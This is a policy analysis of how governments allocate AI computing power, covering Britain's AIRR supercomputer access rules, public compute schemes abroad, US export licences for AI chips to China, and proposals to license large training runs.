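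Vouchers let users pick their own provider, so officials only have to decide who is eligible. But a voucher is useful only if a provider will accept a small, short order. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article by a strategist at the computing company io.net, says that CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three. A discount would not have helped a start-up the article describes, which had signed for GPUs and then had to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price.

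Under subsidised rental, the government agrees prices with providers and pays part of the bill. The user pays the rest, and so has some reason not to waste computing time. But companies that would have paid the full price also get the discount.

### Britain's application rules

The larger AIRR machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each pairing a GPU with a conventional processor. The other is in Cambridge, where Zenith replaced the older Dawn on the application list in October 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs the application process.

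Three of AIRR's access routes differ mainly in the size of their awards. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which is for newcomers and small tests. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* and *AIRR compute opportunity* describe larger awards from before Zenith replaced Dawn.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time allowed | Equivalent number of GPUs running non-stop |
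|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 46–228 |

The Gateway rules combine a quick review with a lottery. One staff member checks whether a project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and whether it supports government priorities. Staff then sort the applications into three tiers. Every fortnight they give computing time to the top tier, favouring people who have not used AIRR before and drawing lots where necessary. Any time left over can go to the middle tier, also by lot. If there were room for 60 projects, with 50 applications in the top tier and 40 in the middle, all 50 would get in and each of the 40 would have a one-in-four chance.

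UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within a month of applying, compared with an average of more than 18 months for the FCC's old hearings. Projects cannot postpone their start, and they lose any computing time left unused after three months. A project that has used over 90 percent of its award can ask for another 50 percent. These rules discourage the kind of hoarding that was common in the commercial market in 2026.

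The lottery is also unlikely to attract the speculators who swamped the FCC's lotteries, because 10,000 GPU-hours expire quickly and are worth only about $27,000 (£20,000) at the October 2026 rental price for H100s. UKRI lets applicants use generative AI to write their proposals, so a polished application is now weak evidence of a serious project. That strengthens the case for a simple quality threshold followed by a draw.

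Universities pay nothing, but subsidy law requires businesses to contribute. For a small firm doing industrial research, the computing time may make up at most 70 percent of the project's cost. If the time is worth £20,000, the project must cost at least £28,600, so the firm spends at least £8,600 of its own. For a large firm developing a product, the limit is 25 percent, so it must spend at least £60,000 for the same computing time. This screens out businesses that would apply only because the time is free. But UKRI provides no money for staff, so a university group that cannot spare a programmer may be unable to use its award.

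### What the evaluation found

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics judged AIRR's first phase a success and called the speed of its construction "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

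These answers come from people who received free computing time, so they are weak evidence that AIRR chose well. The user survey also could not show what rejected applicants would have done with the time. The evaluation was early too, as Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, shows that London Economics' £265,000 contract ended in March 2026, a little over eight months after Isambard-AI opened. The consultants' brief included scientific output, skills, AI adoption and safety, most of which take years to change.

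UKRI could get better evidence from its own lottery. When it draws lots within a tier, the winners and losers should be alike on average, so later differences in their publications or products would show what the computing time added. Losers can reapply, which would make the comparison less clear but still useful.

A companion report on Britain's AI computing investments estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimated a higher return, £8.30, for an older scientific machine. But that study covered five years of past operation, while most of the AI investment is too new to have produced much. Such estimates also depend on what users would have done without the public machines. If a third of the £6 would have arisen anyway on rented machines, the return falls to £4.

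AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period London Economics studied, so its allocation rules had not yet been tested much. A lottery would choose almost the same applicants as a panel of experts when there is room for nearly every reasonable one.

### When start-ups joined the queue

That changed in April 2026, when the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million state venture fund that also allocates time on AIRR. The fund offered each of its first six start-ups up to 1 million free GPU-hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Together they could use up to 6 million hours, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

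TechRadar reported that the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours within three months. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they ran nonstop (5,448 × 8,760 hours). Applicants lose little by asking for more than they need, so the total probably overstates their needs, much as military agencies overstated their need for steel in 1943. But even a quarter of the requested hours would take up about a third of the machine's yearly capacity. London Economics noted that demand already appeared to be reaching the limits of capacity, and singled out Sovereign AI as a cause.

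There is a case for helping these firms. The same article gives the example of a British company that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks, or about 670,000 GPU-hours. That is far more than the Gateway route allows, and most cloud contracts require a longer commitment, but it is well within the Sovereign AI limit.

The case for giving start-ups free computing time is weaker. Akbarpour and colleagues found that governments should usually sell to companies and spend the revenue on people in need. A start-up that investors expect to grow quickly can promise to pay later, and the government has taken a step in this direction. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*, some of the first recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal, which typically lets the holder match another investor's offer before the company accepts it. Taxpayers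 can therefore buy into a firm that does well, but only at the market price. They would get more for their money if the firm repaid the value of the computing time in shares.

### How much more will people want?

The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to forecast demand. Salmon reports that Technopolis expects demand to grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the starting figure is hard to believe if it refers to British users, because it equals about 4 million H100s running all year, more than twice the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

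Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of Britain's current demand for advanced computing. But 15 percent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply, so the estimate must measure something else, perhaps the share of use that survey respondents reported. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities.

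The study's other results are more useful for deciding who should get computing time. National facilities account for just under a third of academic use, and almost half of all users rely on local or private clusters. References to AI in research have grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent in five years, though probably from a low base. A panel of AI specialists may be poorly placed to judge applications from those fields.

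### Are the machines busy?

Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). The supercomputer's director said usage had exceeded expectations. But the university describes total usage only as "millions of GPU hours", which could be a tenth of capacity or most of it.

The difference affects value for money. The machine cost £225 million, or about £1.18 ($1.59) per GPU-hour over four years of continuous use, while an H100 rented for $2.74 per hour in October 2026. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the machine would cost $3.18 per GPU-hour used. By this rough calculation, owning the machine is cheaper than renting only if it is in use more than about 58 percent of the time. Any running costs not included in the £225 million would raise that threshold.

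Some machines can sit idle while researchers queue for others. Bede, a supercomputer shared by universities in northern England, has newer Grace-Hopper chips that are over-subscribed and older Nvidia V100s that are under-subscribed, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). The university is encouraging researchers to apply, particularly for the V100s. If the same budget bought several times as many hours on the V100s as on the Grace-Hopper chips, as in the points schemes described earlier, some users would switch without encouragement.

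Bede is also a working example of shared ownership. When its funding ended in July 2026, six of the eight member universities kept it running, and each took a sixth of the time instead of an eighth. Clear membership helped the service survive, as in the successful commons Ostrom studied, but outside researchers lost their allocation.

Private buyers waste computing time too. TechRadar's article cites an analysis of around 23,000 cloud clusters whose GPUs were active 5 percent of the time on average. The writer's employer has an interest in such figures, and the analysis measured how heavily rented GPUs were used, not whether they were booked. It still suggests that a public machine can compare well with the market without running at 100 percent.

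### Other countries' methods

The United States relies on contributions for much of its public computing capacity. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. The agencies offer time on existing supercomputers, and companies contribute cloud credits and other services. This let the pilot start quickly, but contributors can choose what to give and when to stop. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would need $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the Foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre with a budget of up to $35 million, which would pay for organising access but not for a large stock of chips.

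The Department of Energy builds its own machines, and the newest, Lux, opened in November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD GPUs. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, it offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight GPUs. Half go to the government's Genesis Mission for AI in science, and the rest are for sale. The roughly 504 nodes could supply 4.4 million node-hours a year if they ran nonstop, so the department appears to be planning on about 80 percent of that. Selling half the time gives the operator something AIRR lacks, a market price to compare its own choices with.

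The European Union had chosen 19 AI factories by late 2025. It has been much slower with its planned "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission announced them in February 2025 and had 76 expressions of interest by June, but the formal call slipped from late 2025 into 2026. A year's delay does little harm if the programme has not yet bought the chips, because it can order a newer design, but European researchers and start-ups must rely on smaller machines in the meantime.

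India mainly subsidises GPU rental. Its government invited private providers to compete on price, and by late 2025 it had about 38,000 GPUs available to eligible users at an average of around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. The state pays up to 40 percent of the bill, so the average price before the subsidy was at most about 108 rupees, or $1.25. India also makes much larger awards than Britain. In 2025 it granted the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model, or about 18 million GPU-hours, eighteen times the limit for a British start-up.

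South Korea bought about 13,000 GPUs with a 2025 budget of around 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion). Three domestic cloud companies house them and can use some themselves in return. For its national AI models, the government supported five teams and planned to drop the weakest after each round of evaluation. Judging teams on results instead of proposals should limit the harm from a bad first choice, but teams may focus on whatever the next evaluation measures.

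Chinese cities and provinces give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025. Vouchers make more sense where capacity is idle, because one company's use then takes nothing from another. Chinese press reports that year suggested that as much as 80 percent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. But much of it was probably idle because its chips were poor or its location was inconvenient, and vouchers do not fix either problem.

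Governments usually report how many chips they have bought and how many projects they have admitted. These figures don't show how heavily the chips are used or whether the admitted projects were better than the rejected ones, so there is little basis for ranking these countries' methods by results.

### Small next to private clusters

Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the November 2025 TOP500 ranking and the fifteenth a year later. The ranking overstates its standing because many companies do not enter their AI clusters. In 2026, Anthropic reportedly stopped renting 50,000 H200 GPUs from SpaceX, about nine times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has.

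The government has promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Twenty Isambard-AIs would have about 109,000 GPUs, roughly as many as Google already rents from SpaceX for $920 million a month. £1 billion would cover about six weeks of that rent. Worldwide, scientific computing centres will have about 1.2 million GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Hyperion Research figures in HeadTopics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE*. That is 3 to 4 percent of all the GPUs and custom AI chips in those figures.

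Public programmes can still be useful at this size, because most research does not need a frontier model. But they have to choose between many small projects and one large one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At a third of its chips' rated speed, Isambard-AI would need more than four months to perform that many. A government that wanted to train even a model of that size would have to stop about 1,000 other projects while it ran.

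### Does the money go to the companies that already dominate?

Davies and Vipra warn that public computing money may strengthen the companies that already control AI infrastructure. They see this risk most directly in vouchers, which may simply subsidise them.

The earlier example of 100 units of capacity shows how that can happen. Suppose researchers account for a tenth of demand and the government gives them a voucher worth 20 for each unit they use. With supply fixed, the market price rises from 100 to 102. Researchers now pay 82 and use 10.9 units instead of 10. The vouchers cost the government 218. Because every customer pays the higher price, the capacity's owners collect an extra 200, most of it from commercial users.

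Public ownership would also raise prices in the short run. If the government bought the same 10.9 units and gave them to researchers, the price for everyone else would rise to 102, then fall back in the long run as more capacity came into use. Britain's programme is too small to move prices much, since Isambard-AI has well under 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

At that scale, the objection is mostly about who profits from the purchases. Nvidia earns a large margin on each chip, and thousands of researchers learn to write software for its chips by using a machine full of them. But ownership, unlike vouchers, protects the public against rent increases like those of 2026.

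Davies and Vipra make five proposals for keeping more of the value in public hands, and Britain has followed them unevenly. One is that governments should protect computing strategy from industry lobbying. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page names Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE as partners in the programme, but these companies also supply its machines. This makes it harder to tell whether officials chose a system because it was best for users, though it isn't evidence of improper influence.

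They also want governments to use their purchases to shape the market. Britain's £36 million upgrade in Cambridge uses AMD chips. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), the minister for AI presented this as a way to diversify the country's technology. The order brings AMD business and strengthens the government's position in its next negotiation with Nvidia. It does not reduce dependence further up the supply chain, because AMD also relies on TSMC and the same three memory makers.

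A third proposal is to attach conditions to access. A programme could require academic users to publish their models and data, so that people without an award benefit too. Sovereign AI's right of first refusal is a sort of condition, but it mainly benefits the fund as an investor. A fourth proposal is to provide other resources alongside the computing time, which would help groups that now win awards they cannot use. Paying for a few hundred research programmers might help these groups more than another thousand GPUs, and none of that money would go to a chip designer.

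The last option is to tackle market concentration directly, because no research programme can create a competitor to Nvidia or Amazon by itself. A government could also obtain capacity without buying it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* supports a parliamentary committee's suggestion that large AI infrastructure projects set aside some computing power for the national interest, but says this would not be enough. Setting capacity aside would still cost developers something, and they could respond by building elsewhere.

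## What do export licences show about allocating chips by permit?

US export licences are the largest working system for allocating AI chips by permit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, uses them to decide whether companies in dozens of countries may buy advanced AI chips. By comparison, UKRI decides who may use about 5,400 GPUs in Bristol. Export licences are an unusual way to allocate chips because officials can block a sale but cannot choose who gets the chips instead.

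### When an exporter needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, its destination and who owns the buyer. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to sell them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This ownership rule dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the company's data centre is, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

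The rules still apply after a chip's first sale, so a Malaysian company may need American permission to resell one. They also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American tools and software. Export licensing can therefore block sales from factories that a priority order under the Defense Production Act cannot reach.

BIS judges each application by a standard it sets in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts with no presumption either way. The government can open a market just by changing the standard, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

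### Quotas by country

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to set rules for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the new controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the framework put countries into three groups:

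- Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could have as many chips as they wanted.
- Buyers in 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China, and in Macau faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had a default quota of 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 H100s.

The quotas covered 2025 to 2027, and a country could get up to twice as many chips by making security commitments to the US government. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* reports that an exemption for small orders let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s.

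Every country in the third group started with the same quota, so India's initial limit was the same as Portugal's. Equal quotas ignore differences in need, as equal rations do in Weitzman's model, and these countries' needs differed greatly.

Large cloud companies could get round the quotas. An approved company could build data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than India's default quota. Indian firms would have had a strong reason to rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead of buying chips.

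Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The announcement left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Some read it as letting Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips, until BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 ownership rule had always stayed in force. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters sent in the intervening year. BIS did not tell data centres to stop using those chips. Resuming licensing after a gap like this does not disable chips that have already been delivered.

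### Paying for permission to sell to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the earlier American limits on exports to China, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent chip in return for licences. In December, President Trump cleared the much faster H200 for export to China with a 25 percent fee, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

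These payments may conflict with American law. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers forbids charging for licence applications. The rules for the H200 make this problem easier to avoid because they cover only chips exported from the United States. Chips from Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first, and the government can collect the money then as an import duty.

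A 25 percent fee also gives American buyers an advantage. Nvidia keeps $75 of every $100 that a Chinese customer pays, so the customer has to offer about $133 to match an American who offers $100. During a shortage, the fee works like a priority rule for American buyers, and officials do not have to check order books. But it gives the treasury an interest in approving sales. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 would have brought in about $6.6 billion, which might have made it harder for an official who thought the sales dangerous to argue against them.

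The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- China and Macau will receive at most half as many units of the product as customers in the United States;
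- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned companies cannot rent the chips;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before export.

AI chips have so few sellers that an agency can decide on licence applications individually. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected only about 100 more applications a year. The War Production Board, by contrast, had to abandon its first scheme for metals because it could not review every manufacturer. Checking whether the certifications are true takes much more work than deciding on the applications.

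On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* and Outlook India give the quantities for some of the buyers, who together account for about 60 percent of the approved chips:

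| Chinese buyer | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | No |
| DiDi | about 100,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The disclosed figures cannot settle whether it had, but they repeatedly show approvals of 75,000 chips for one buyer from one supplier, so BIS probably used a standard cap. As a result, DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got permission for more chips than Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers.

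It is also hard to see how exporters could honestly have certified that these sales would not delay American orders. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5-nanometre family of processes, which had no spare capacity, and Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. Perhaps exporters relied on existing stock, or BIS accepted a narrow definition of delay.

The approvals led to few shipments. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but had received none, and in July a Commerce Department official said shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. This may be partly due to Beijing, as Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Such sales need the consent of both governments, so an American permit alone is not enough.

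### First refusal for American buyers

The January rule's promise not to delay American orders resembles a requirement in a bill that Congress had dropped a month earlier. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made chip exporters offer their products to Americans before selling them to China or another "country of concern". The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025.

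The exporter would first have given public notice of the chips for at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* lists what it would then have had to certify:

1. Americans had a right of first refusal on the chips.
2. The exporter had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the sale to create one. In the Senate text this promise covered the following 12 months.
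3. Foreign buyers were not getting a better price or better terms.
4. The buyer would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside its own country.

Under the House version in the U.S. Congress, Commerce would have had to deny any application without the first-refusal certification.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a co-sponsor of the bill, said it would stop American start-ups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry (quoted in MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*).

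Nvidia has denied that it ever deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. But Huang says that Nvidia fills orders first come, first served. If so, a Chinese order placed in March ships before an American one placed in April, and the American customer waits longer than if Nvidia sold nothing to China.

The length of that wait depends on how many chips Nvidia exports. Its data-centre sales were about $108 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At $30,000 a chip, the 879,000 chips that BIS approved equal about three weeks of those sales, and the 3.4 million that exporters requested equal about twelve. This overstates the delay somewhat, since AMD would have supplied some of the chips. American buyers would barely notice exports at the approved volume but would have good reason to complain at the requested volume.

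Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected that a Chinese buyer would not negotiate seriously over chips that an American could take at the last minute, and that public notice of each deal would help Nvidia's foreign competitors. Americans' right to take the chips would probably have little effect on prices in a severe shortage, when an American would pay as much as the Chinese buyer, or in a glut, when few Americans would use it, but it would have more effect between these extremes.

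Brookings also found the definition of a backlog too vague. The bill counted orders that a seller could not fill within a "commercially standard" time, so a company could be in breach because it estimated delivery times cautiously or because a foundry ran late. Taken literally, the condition would have banned nearly all exports to China in 2026, because sellers normally had a backlog of American orders.

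CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* called the bill protectionism because it covered older chips that posed no security threat. CSIS also thought there was no shortage, and quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings argued that electricity was the real limit and quoted Amazon and Microsoft executives who said so. That was a reasonable reading of late 2025, but CNAS found both memory and advanced logic very short by May 2026. This undermines the objection about the shortage but not the one about vague terms.

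Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators left the bill out of the fiscal 2026 defence act after a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. In December 2026 Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies and that he did not know the details of the bill.

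### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit equals about 750 H100s and applies to one data centre or to several that share work, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS reviews applications case by case.

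At a third of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform the operations that went into training GPT-4. The threshold therefore allows companies to run models and train small ones, but not to train frontier models. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. This would help it serve customers, because different customers can use separate machines, but it could not easily train one large model across the sites.

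The rule makes data-centre operators check who owns their customers, a task BIS could never do itself. Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

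The same rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so American cloud companies can again get chips more easily than local ones. The new conditions for foundries also put some foreign chip designers at a disadvantage. Designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

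Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to license rented computing. BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing, because nothing leaves the data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests that BIS thought it didn't already have it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster thinks that position could be challenged.

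There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules this way, and the disclaimer makes vigorous enforcement less certain.

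### What Congress may add

Eastland reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict their companies' remote access to advanced chips.
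- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools, after a period of negotiation with allies. Toolmakers would need permission to service restricted machines already in China, a softer rule than the outright ban in earlier drafts.

The AI Overwatch Act would take the decision on Blackwell chips away from BIS by banning their export for 18 months. A ban leaves exporters less to lobby for, and nobody has to judge whether a certification is honest. However, BIS could not adjust the ban if circumstances changed during that time.

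Tracking the location of chips could make every other rule easier to enforce. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. But in the week of the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can locate its processors for government audits.

### Where the blocked chips go

How a ban affects other buyers depends on whether producers are already making all they can. The earlier example had 100 units of computing capacity. Each unit cost 20 a year to run, and new units cost another 40 a year to build. Suppose Chinese buyers make up a fifth of demand at every price, and the government bans sales to them.

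| | Price | Chinese buyers get | Others get | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year, no ban | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| This year, with ban | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long run, no ban | 60 | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Long run, with ban | 60 | 0 | 96 | 96 |

In the first year, the ban moves 20 units to other buyers and halves the price, and the owners lose 5,000 of their 8,000 in rent. But a price of 50 does not cover the full cost of 60, so owners stop replacing units that wear out. Capacity shrinks to 96, and other buyers end up with what they would have had without a ban.

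The long-run result assumes that each new unit costs the same to build. If larger sales make chips cheaper, for example by spreading the cost of research, lost exports could leave other buyers worse off. CSIS makes a version of this argument, warning that lost exports will slow American innovation. For now the losses look bearable. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue, and still could not fill all its orders.

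Because capacity was full in 2026, nearly every chip that Nvidia did not sell to China had another buyer. Chips made for a single market would be less likely to have one. When the US government began to require licences for the H20, which was made for China, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

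The remote-access rule may soon discourage investment in rented capacity. It took effect in the same month that rents for some new chips started to fall. If data centres in Malaysia cannot replace their Chinese tenants, their chips will sit idle or rent for less, and investors will build fewer such data centres.

### Smuggling, substitutes and delay

Smugglers appear to have delivered far more computing power to China than the H200 licences did. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, while licensed H200 shipments were still very few in July 2026. Smugglers sell to whoever pays most, so a ban they can evade brings back the market allocation that officials were trying to prevent and gives part of the rent to criminals. The legal route may also have been open to smuggling, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Nvidia's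 applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to handle some sales.

Opponents of the controls think their main effect is to help Chinese chipmakers. A former congressman writes in a Townhall opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for that put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

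Losing access to American chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. China has subsidised its chip industry since 2014, long before the 2022 chip controls, and Huawei has also benefited from priority at SMIC. Chinese firms also cannot easily copy the satellite makers, because they still lack the most advanced tools. Even if each of those 572,000 accelerators matched an H100, the six-month total would be less than a third of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone.

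Most of the evidence that export controls have delayed Chinese laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In August 2025, the press reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after trouble training on Huawei's chips. Neither account shows how much sooner DeepSeek would have released its models with more Nvidia chips. Chinese developers still had about two-thirds of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, so the controls have not kept them from competing for users.

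## Should large training runs need a licence?

A training licence would be a safety measure that controls whether a chip owner may run a training job above a stated amount of compute, whereas an export licence controls who may have the chips. An agency that allocates chips tries to get the most value from a limited supply, and would have little to do if there were enough for everyone. The case for a training licence does not depend on a shortage, and may be stronger when chips are cheap because more developers can afford a large run. A developer refused a licence would keep its chips and could use them for other work, so the refusal would not free computing power for anyone else.

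Suppose a training run would earn its developer $500 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice what the developer would earn. But if the developer can pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $100 million, so it goes ahead. A court can make the developer pay compensation only after the damage, and only up to what the developer has. These figures are invented, and people disagree most about the real probability.

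### Why regulate the computing power?

Sastry and colleagues, who consider compute easier to control than data or algorithms, see three uses for that control:

- Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could report large training runs, for example, or an international registry could record who holds each AI chip.
- Allocation means steering computing power towards beneficial work, sharing it among more countries, or changing the overall pace of AI progress.
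- Enforcement means stopping forbidden runs. Chips could have built-in limits on how many of them can work together, or a risky run could need the consent of several parties.

A training licence would mainly serve visibility and enforcement, because the application tells the regulator about the run and a refusal stops it. The paper includes conflicting views on which of these measures are desirable. It recommends exempting small-scale computing and using such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. It also warns that some specialised models could be dangerous even if trained with little compute, and a licence for large runs would miss those.

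### How a licence would work

The details are open, but a scheme would probably need four steps:

1. The developer estimates the total number of operations in the run and applies if the total exceeds the threshold.
2. The application describes the planned tests for dangerous abilities and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
3. The agency refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as a pause partway through for outside testing.
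4. Cloud companies ask to see the licence before they rent out enough chips to cross the threshold.

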